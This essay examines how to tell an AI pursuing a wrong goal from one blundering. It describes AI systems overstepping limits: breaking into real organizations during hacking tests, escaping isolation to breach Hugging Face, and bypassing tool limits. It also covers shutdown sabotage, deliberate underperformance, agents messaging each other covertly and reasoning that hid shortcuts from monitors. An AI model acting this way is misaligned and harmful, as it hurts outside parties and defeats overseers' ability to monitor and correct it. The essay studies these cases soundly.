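A machine might achieve its goals without force by persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more useful evidence because people can tell an experimenter they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

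The AI defeated the canvassers by persuading donors, who had no particular reason to treat it as an enemy. The donors might have been harder to persuade if they had known that the money would pay for an invasion, or if a canvasser had been there to point out weaknesses in the AI's case.

Secret persuasion would be harder for opponents to answer, but it might also be harder to do. Suppose a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy. The subject might not come up often, and the chatbot couldn't argue too forcefully without revealing what it was doing.

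A machine that argued openly could make its whole case at once, but its opponents could hear the argument and answer it. It matters how much influence the machine would keep after they answered, because hardly anyone in politics gets to argue unopposed.

### A network with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with help from a security firm. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost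 $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

The missing security team matters most for judging whether the models could beat people. Zero Energy's designers did resist the models, but only through defenses they built in advance, and nobody responded during the attack. In 15 hours, a good security team might notice the intruder and disconnect the machines it was using, or it might notice nothing. The test can't settle this, because the models never had to hide or to recover after being discovered.

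The results are still strong evidence of competence. Finding a way through a network that experts had tried to secure is difficult, and the models did it repeatedly without human help. The low cost is also worrying, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Suppose defenders on watch could stop GPT-6.2 Astra 95% of the time. Fifty attempts would cost about $8,400, and if each had the same 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 92%. Real defenders would learn something from each failed attack, which should lower the chances of the next one.

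### Does intelligence give power over people?

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that people who worry about superintelligence overrate what intelligence can do. He borrows the idea of friction from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Equipment breaks down, information turns out to be wrong, and other people are the greatest source of friction. Elkus complains that only humans experience friction in stories of AI takeover. The machine in these stories needs people to do everything for it, yet never has serious trouble getting them to cooperate.

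His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many people had thought Putin clever, and he controlled a large army and secret services with networks of informants. But he planned the invasion almost alone, and nobody around him could safely contradict him. Informants told spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for their superiors, and Putin ended up believing that Ukraine would hardly fight. Being smarter would not have helped him much if all his information was false.

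Elkus also gives examples of people outwitting machines, such as the Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the fare-setting software into raising fares. Like the Go researchers, the drivers had the advantage of studying a system that followed fixed rules until they found a way to exploit it. A machine that detected what they were doing and changed its rules would have been a harder opponent.

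Elkus is right that a clever plan is not enough to win. The same point underlies the objection that giving a man ten billion dollars would make him more powerful but no more intelligent. If Armstrong's machine made an excellent plan but lost because its generals lied about how many tanks they had, the defeat would reflect the generals' dishonesty more than the machine's reasoning, unless the machine should have known not to trust them.

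However, friction also affects people trying to stop a machine, who would have to persuade one another too, often with bad information and little time. Elkus asks why public health authorities, with so many experts, couldn't get Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He means this as a warning to would-be masterminds, but the same difficulty may hinder efforts to organize people against a machine.

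Since Elkus wrote, machines have become more persuasive than debate champions and about as good as professionals at forecasting. Both abilities should reduce friction, but they don't remove it. A donation is a much smaller thing to ask of someone than treason, and a machine's forecasts would suffer, as Putin's did, if the people supplying its information had reasons to lie.

It is also hard to learn about machines from powerful people, because the differences in intelligence between politicians are fairly small. It isn't surprising, then, that money, allies and luck do more to explain who wins. Height may likewise do little to explain which professional basketball players are best, because nearly all of them are tall, even though height matters in basketball. A machine might differ from people in intelligence far more than people differ from one another. Humans, for example, gained power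 over chimpanzees by cooperating and building on what earlier generations had learned, not mainly by luck. Individual intelligence is only part of the explanation, since a person alone in a forest with no tools might not get the better of a chimpanzee.

Resources, cooperation and luck may well matter more than intelligence in struggles between people, and could decide a struggle with a machine that was only slightly cleverer. It is harder to know how much they would matter against a vastly more intelligent machine. That depends partly on whether the machine could turn its intelligence into resources and allies before anyone stopped it. Elkus doesn't think his objections decisively refute the disaster stories.

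### What a fair contest has to control

A contest meant to compare the abilities of people and machines has to control both sides' resources and preparation, the number of attempts, and the opponents' skill and incentives.

Resources include information as well as money and computing power. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were given. If a person and a machine tie on such questions, they may just have stayed equally close to the price, so the tie shows little about how well either would do without it.

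Both sides should also have the same chance to prepare. The Go adversary practised on KataGo, which never got to practise on the adversary. A fairer match would let both sides study each other and change their play between games, as human champions do. It would also test how quickly each side can learn.

If enough forecasters enter a contest, some will do well by luck. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots entered in the spring of 2026 and that the organizers compared the professionals with the ten bots that finished highest. If 173 people each guessed ten coin tosses, about two would probably get at least nine right and seem skilled. The top bots were surely more than lucky, but some luck probably helped them reach the top ten. Dominus corrects for this problem. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and if each had a one-in-20 chance of seeming to beat the market by luck,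 about 26 would seem to do so. After the correction, none had beaten the market.

The opponents' skill can change how impressive a result looks. A bot in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup finished 33rd in a field of 1,130, in the top 3%, but most of the people it beat had answered few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* also compares it with the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. It was 33rd in that group too, which is below the middle.

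Incentives partly explain this. A casual entrant who forgets about the Cup after a week loses nothing, while outside teams in the bot contest were competing for $50,000. Interrogators in a Turing test may make less effort than a bank clerk who will lose her job if she is fooled. People defending their country would have stronger incentives than any of them, which is one reason to be careful about using a game to predict a war.

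An unfair contest can still be useful. If the question is whether a machine could defeat the people it would actually face, each side should have the resources and preparation it would have in reality. If the institute had put a security team on watch in Zero Energy, it would have learned more by giving the team an ordinary company's staff and budget than by matching the team's budget to the model's $168.

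## Experiments that separate a wrong goal from a mistake

In a contest, everyone knows what counts as winning, so observers could call KataGo's loss of a ring of stones a mistake. Outside games, a machine that does harm may have failed at the task its designers set or succeeded at a different one. Experimenters can tell which happened by creating a situation where the two goals require different actions and watching whether the machine still acts skilfully.

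### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied, so it had to learn general skills rather than memorize a route. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

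Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent would have died or got stuck on the way. They think goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a skilful agent with the wrong goal can bring about far worse results.

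Running right and running to the coin had earned the same rewards in training, so nothing had steered the agent towards the goal its designers intended.

Counting coins alone would have been misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

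The agent's behaviour fitted both "run right" and "reach the wall at the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time. However, the part of the program that estimates how well the game is going gave its highest ratings just before the wall. This part and the part that chooses moves had learned different wrong goals, so describing the agent as having a single goal is a simplification, even for a program this small.

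Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This improved the agents' results, but those that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after things had gone wrong. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. The CoinRun agent therefore has a blind spot as well as a wrong goal, unlike Armstrong's machine, which may know exactly what its owner meant. "It runs right" is the better description for predicting the agent's behavior, but someone who wants to repair it needs to know about the blind spot.

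Langosco and colleagues found that the problem was easy to fix, since the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But designers have to guess which two goals their training has failed to separate. In CoinRun they knew, because they had deliberately designed the training not to separate them.

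In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent pursued an instrumental goal as if it were the final one. It earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. Gathering spare keys was competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but chasing the pictures was a mistake even for an agent whose goal was to collect keys.

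### An agent or a routine

Whether behaviour looks goal-directed is partly a matter of judgement, so Langosco and colleagues also proposed a calculation. They tried it on programs that moved around a small grid, and compared two explanations of each program's moves. The first is that the program was heading for some square. They worked out how probable the moves would be for each possible target and averaged the results. The second is that the program was following a fixed rule with no goal, and they averaged over the possible rules in the same way. If the first explanation makes the moves more probable but the program earns little reward, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization.

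One program kept walking to the place where the goal had been during training, and another reached the goal wherever it was. The calculation gave each a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. A third program had memorized a single path and moved at random when it started somewhere else, and its probability was about 7%. The calculation therefore detects whether a program has a goal, and the reward shows whether that goal is the right one.

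Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance how likely each goal is. But an investigator can use the same idea without the arithmetic. If she suspected that the warehouse machine had let its food rot to save on electricity, she could change the hours when electricity is cheap. If the machine promptly shifted its cooling to the new cheap hours and the food still rotted, that would be good evidence that it was skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. If the temperature varied regardless of the price, a fault would be more likely.

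### Splitting error into bias and variance

The CoinRun agent failed in much the same way each time, but language models often give a different wrong answer on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this inconsistency to study whether more capable models would fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

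They gave a model the same question, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its separate answers scatter around that average. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, and a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, after adding up each quantity over all the questions:

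$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 (100%) means all its error comes from inconsistency.

Two models can have the same average squared error even when their mistakes follow different patterns. Suppose both answer a four-option question correctly 10% of the time. The first picks the same wrong option in the other 90% of its attempts, while the second picks each wrong option 30% of the time. To calculate the squared error, we write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. Both models are wrong 90% of the time, so their average squared error is 1.8.

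The first model's average answer has 0.1 for the right option and 0.9 for the wrong option it usually picks. The correct values are 1 and 0, so both are off by 0.9, and the squared bias is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. The remaining 0.18 is variance. The second model's average answer has 0.1 for the right option and 0.3 for each of the three wrong ones, so its squared bias is 0.81 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.08.

| | Same wrong option each time | Errors spread over three options |
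|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Squared bias | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence, squared error | 10% | 40% |
| Error-incoherence, logarithmic measure | about 11% | about 73% |

The last row uses the measure behind Hägele and colleagues' main results for multiple-choice questions. This measure averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. It puts the two models in the same order but much further apart. The 73% depends partly on a tiny constant that the researchers add because zero has no logarithm. They report that different versions of the measure gave qualitatively similar results in their experiments, but a particular percentage means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

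### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. For the software fixes, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and measured how far the result was from passing every test. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

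| Change | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| The model reasons longer or takes more actions | Rises in all the settings |
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Falls |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | Stays level or rises, with noisy results |
| Larger model imitating the step-by-step procedure | Rises |
| Experimenters allow more reasoning | Falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
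| Experimenters average several answers | Falls |

The first result could mean only that models think longer about hard questions. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were more inconsistent, although they were about as accurate. This is the paper's best evidence, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. For some questions, short arguments may be able to make only one answer plausible, while long arguments can make several plausible. Longer attempts at those questions would then vary more, whichever model produced them.

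Averaging answers makes a model more consistent without improving its average answer. If someone averaged 32 answers from the second model in the example, the variance would fall from 0.72 to about 0.02 and error-incoherence would fall to about 2%. The average would still give the right option a weight of only 0.1, and the drop in error-incoherence would not mean that the model had acquired a goal.

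Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will get closer to what they rewarded, and more of its remaining errors will be consistent. Russell had this danger in mind when he said that any list of what people value would leave something out.

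### Whether test answers reveal a goal

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. In its example, a model has a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of the model's error is variance, but it makes so little error that it might be extremely good at achieving its goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent.

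The critique also disputes the emphasis on model size. In Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Even where it rose, as in the step-by-step procedure, the small models had more bias because they couldn't do the task, not because they had a different goal. A child who always writes that 7 times 8 is 54 also has a high bias, but she isn't trying to get the answer wrong. So a consistent error is not enough to show that a machine has a wrong goal. The CoinRun experiment is better evidence because the agent was skilled at reaching its destination.

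Inconsistent answers don't rule out a wrong goal either. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. That AI loses track of its goal within a single run, whereas error-incoherence measures differences between separate runs. Suppose thirty copies of an AI each run a power plant. If every copy drifts from one thing to another, there will be thirty different accidents. But if each copy settles on its own unwanted goal and sticks to it for a year, with one secretly selling electricity and another disabling alarms to improve its safety record, the outcomes would also vary widely between plants. Error-incoherence could be just as high, even though every copy was pursuing a goal competently.

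One of the researchers accepted much of this in a reply to the critique. The researcher said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, that they had not studied whether the errors within a single run were consistent with one another, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

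A defender of the paper could still argue that thirty copies with thirty different goals are less frightening than thirty that share one goal, because they would have more trouble cooperating. This argument matters if machines could defeat people through numbers, as in Karnofsky's scenario, but it is weaker if one copy could do enough damage alone.

The software repairs are the study's closest tasks to long ones, and there too the attempts with more actions were more inconsistent. But the models were from 2025, and passing different tests on different attempts is weak evidence about what a model would pursue over days or weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's later break-ins on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network were successes, so they don't contradict a finding about errors, but they do show that a model can repeatedly reach the same difficult result over many hours. If the institute had told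 it to stay out, the same results would have counted as errors due almost entirely to bias.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that steadily pursuing a fixed goal is only a tiny share of the ways a complicated system could behave, so they don't expect a model to do it without considerable effort from its developers. In the critique, Claude Opus 4.5 replied that the same is true of producing grammatical English. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build ones that can finish long tasks. The rarity of goal-directed systems is therefore a poor reason to expect developers to fail to produce one.

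### Other reasons for changing answers

A perfectly consistent model might answer a question differently each time because the question has two reasonable readings, or because the model has no preference and must pick something. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In one experiment, researchers told models to work through some problems and also to allow a shutdown, and the models often sabotaged the shutdown. Other researchers found that this behavior, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When a later experiment added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

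Graham and colleagues also criticize how Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence. When a model's most common answer is correct, the logarithmic measure counts practically all of its error as variance. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of about 67%. If its accuracy rises to 60%, the score rises to almost 100%, although its wrong answers are still all the same. (With squared error, the score rises from 40% to 60%.) So a model can look more incoherent just because it has become more accurate. Graham and colleagues found that most conventional measures of inconsistency in Hägele and colleagues' data fell as models grew.

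Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked a model each one 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The researchers don't claim this proves the models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

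Models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits did much worse. One had been trained on insecure computer code, and earlier work had found that this made it behave badly in many other ways. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another had been trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers had reported that it took on his persona. But it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was.

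That looks more like a model that brings up Hitler whatever the question than one with a malicious plan. A monstrous recommendation from it would be poor evidence of a stable goal. These models are also poor stand-ins for Armstrong's machine, though following their advice could do a person just as much harm.

### What a model writes while it reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators evidence they could not get from the CoinRun agent. For example, a programmer might ask a model for a function that sorts names and get code that works only for the three lists in the tests. If the model wrote in its reasoning that the tests contain only three lists and that storing the answers would be quicker, it understood the task and took a shortcut. If it described a real sorting method and the code contains a slip, the failure was probably a mistake.

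This evidence is only good while models have no incentive to hide their reasons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which an error caused a penalty for shortcuts to apply to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. Anyone monitoring only the words would have thought the model was improving.

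In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Training may only have weakened the habit of mentioning shortcuts, just as CoinRun's training strengthened the habit of running right, so the episode doesn't show that the model planned to deceive anyone. Either way, an investigator can no longer treat silence about a shortcut as good evidence that the model didn't take one.

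Written reasoning can be incomplete for other reasons. Cheng reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's Astra can do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence, which may leave nothing to read. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

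Investigators who can't rely on the model's reasoning can still change the situation. The programmer could replace the three lists with thousands of new ones, so that storing the answers no longer works. If the model then wrote a proper sorting function, it had been able to do so all along and had taken the shortcut anyway. If it failed, it had probably taken the shortcut because it couldn't write one. But a model can also fail on purpose, which Google discusses in its report as deliberate underperformance.

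## Harm caused by AI systems in use

Outside the laboratory, an investigator usually arrives after the event and at first has little evidence except the damage. The amount of damage is a poor guide to the competence of whatever caused it. The virus that causes Covid-19 has no brain, and its genetic code of about 30,000 letters would fit on about ten printed pages. Yet the pandemic did far more harm in 2020 and 2021 than any army, leading to about 14.9 million excess deaths by the World Health Organization's estimate.

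Software can do great harm without being clever. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new code on the computers that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. A technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and on that server the change revived a function that the firm had abandoned years before. The function was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but the part of the system that kept count no longer worked with it. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

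The program ruined Knight about as fast as anyone could have done on purpose, but the losses served no goal that anyone had given it. It could lose so much because it traded directly on the market with the firm's money, and the staff couldn't find the fault in time.

### From the damage to its cause

Suppose an investigator doesn't know whether a machine burned down its factory for the insurance money or because it misread a thermometer. She can compare the two explanations using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

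$$\frac{P(\text{pursuit}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{blunder}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{pursuit})}{P(\text{blunder})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{pursuit})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{blunder})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the machine competently pursued the insurance money with its probability if the machine blundered.

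All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the investigator first thinks the two explanations are equally likely. If a fire is equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she still thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine was trying to get the money. A bigger fire wouldn't change her estimate unless big fires were more likely under one explanation than the other.

Then she learns that on the evening of the fire, the machine turned off the sprinklers, disconnected the alarm and sent the night watchman to another site. All three steps would help a machine whose goal was a fire, while a machine that had misread a thermometer would have taken them only by coincidence. If the three steps together are 100 times more likely under competent pursuit than under a misreading, the odds become 100 to 1, and the probability of competent pursuit rises to 100/101, or about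 99%.

She might have reached 100 by giving the sprinklers, the alarm and the watchman ratios of 5, 5 and 4 and multiplying them. Multiplying them is valid only if the obstacles were separate. If one routine maintenance order covered all three, she has only one piece of evidence, and with a ratio of 5 the probability is about 83%. If she had started with only a 1% chance that a machine would burn down a factory for money, a ratio of 100 would raise it to about 50%.

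She should also consider explanations the formula omits. If the factory's owner had secretly told the machine to turn everything off, the three steps would be just as likely, but they would be evidence of the owner's planning.

### What to look for in the records

The most useful evidence that a machine is pursuing a goal is behavior that a blunder would seldom produce, such as persisting by changing its method when one fails. A machine that finds a door locked, tries another and then looks for a key is probably trying to get in. Knight's program kept trading for 45 minutes, but it did the same thing over and over and would have continued whatever happened to the firm's money.

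Even a change of method can be misleading evidence of competence when many attempts can be made with little effort. After vaccines and earlier infections had given people some immunity to the coronavirus, new variants still infected many of them. The virus copied itself an enormous number of times with random errors, and some of the altered copies could spread. This involved no search for a way around the vaccines. Persistence is better evidence of competence when a machine succeeds after a few well-chosen attempts.

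The investigator can also check whether the outcome recurs when the conditions change. She could put a copy of the factory machine in a simulation where the sprinklers have a different switch. If the copy finds the new switch and turns the sprinklers off, she has a much stronger case than if it presses the old one again. Low error-incoherence alone isn't enough, since a simple fault can also repeat itself.

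She should ask what each step was good for, because the more closely the steps fit one purpose, the harder it is to explain them as accidents. Disconnecting an alarm helps to start a fire and is useful for little else, while buying fuel would help with almost anything a factory does.

Finally, she should work out how much of the success came from access or luck. A system that already has access may need little skill to succeed, and an unintelligent player can survive the banknote game if it happens to give the wrong answer at the right time.

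### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had passed it on for investigation.

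Anthropic asked its Claude model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer.

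The tip would have been a poor attempt to mislead detectives, because a good lie would have given them something to follow up. It was adequate as a response to a form-filling exercise. It is therefore weak evidence of skill, and it gives no reason to think that the model wanted to obstruct the police. It does suggest that the model was bad at telling an exercise from a murder inquiry. The tip might have wasted days of work if it had reached a detective, but that harm would not have shown that the model was more skilful.

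Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

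Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This shows some competence, but not much, since getting around one limit may take only one idea, and Anthropic says the flaw that let Claude run commands was basic. The models seem to have been trying to finish the work they had been given, and by that standard they did well, although Anthropic wanted them to stop. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, and by adjusting its training to change what the models do when they are stuck.

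### Break-ins that began as tests

Some models have done more serious damage during hacking tests. In a capture-the-flag test, the tester hides secret information, called the flag, on another computer and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models attacked real organizations while looking for flags. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits.

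In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a closer study of the first three. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence available to the models, to see whether they would act differently.

| Model | Outcome of the original run | Behaviour when restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached a real company's database and took several hundred rows of data | Attacked much less often when there were clues that it had no permission |
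| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept attacking when the signs that the systems were real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Usually carried on with the attack |

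The models used basic techniques, and Anthropic found that they hadn't exploited any complex flaws. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Its success owes a lot to the number of attempts, because even if only one company in 9,000 has a basic security weakness, scanning them all will find it.

Mythos 5 showed more sign of planning. It needed an account to publish its package, an email address to open the account and, at first, a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money for the phone number, failed and found another way. These steps fit one purpose closely and would make little sense as accidents. The attack on everyone who might download the package was competent, but the security company became a victim largely by chance. The model didn't know the company existed until an automatic scanner there installed the package.

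In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, partly because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. If Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken real systems for simulated ones, stronger evidence that they were real should have stopped it more often. In the reruns, it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked. When the researchers showed other copies of the model the same computer output without the surrounding context, those copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

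Its new explanation is that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A reckless model can be good at its task while giving too little weight to everything else, like the delivery robot that drives through gardens because its score doesn't include them. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unmistakable, and Opus 4.7 responded to clues about permission, so neither was completely indifferent to the limits of the task.

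In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The comparison is hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

These incidents were rare. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization, about one in 23,500. But most of those runs may have given the model no reason or no way to leave the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%, and that its actions affected real people and organizations.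 The tests were different, so internet access alone can't explain the gap between the two rates. Still, behaviour that is rare overall can be common in runs where a model has the opportunity.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models tried to hack outsiders 19 times in the UK tests. An attempt is evidence about a model's goal, but only a successful one is strong evidence about its skill.

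### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's own systems.

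Access explains less of this outcome than it does for Anthropic's models, which used a connection that was already open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been misusing, the agents found new ways to exploit it. A mistake would rarely get past so many separate obstacles.

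However, no single agent carried out the whole break-in. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave messages for one another, shared what they discovered and divided up the work. The break-in is therefore good evidence of what the group could do, but weaker evidence of what one agent could do alone.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. This suggests that most of the agents were stuck and looking for answers, and that breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal. If they had wanted to attack Hugging Face for its own sake, there would be no obvious reason for unsolved tasks to dominate. Some agents, however, went on to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group, without asking whether these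 helped with their own tasks.

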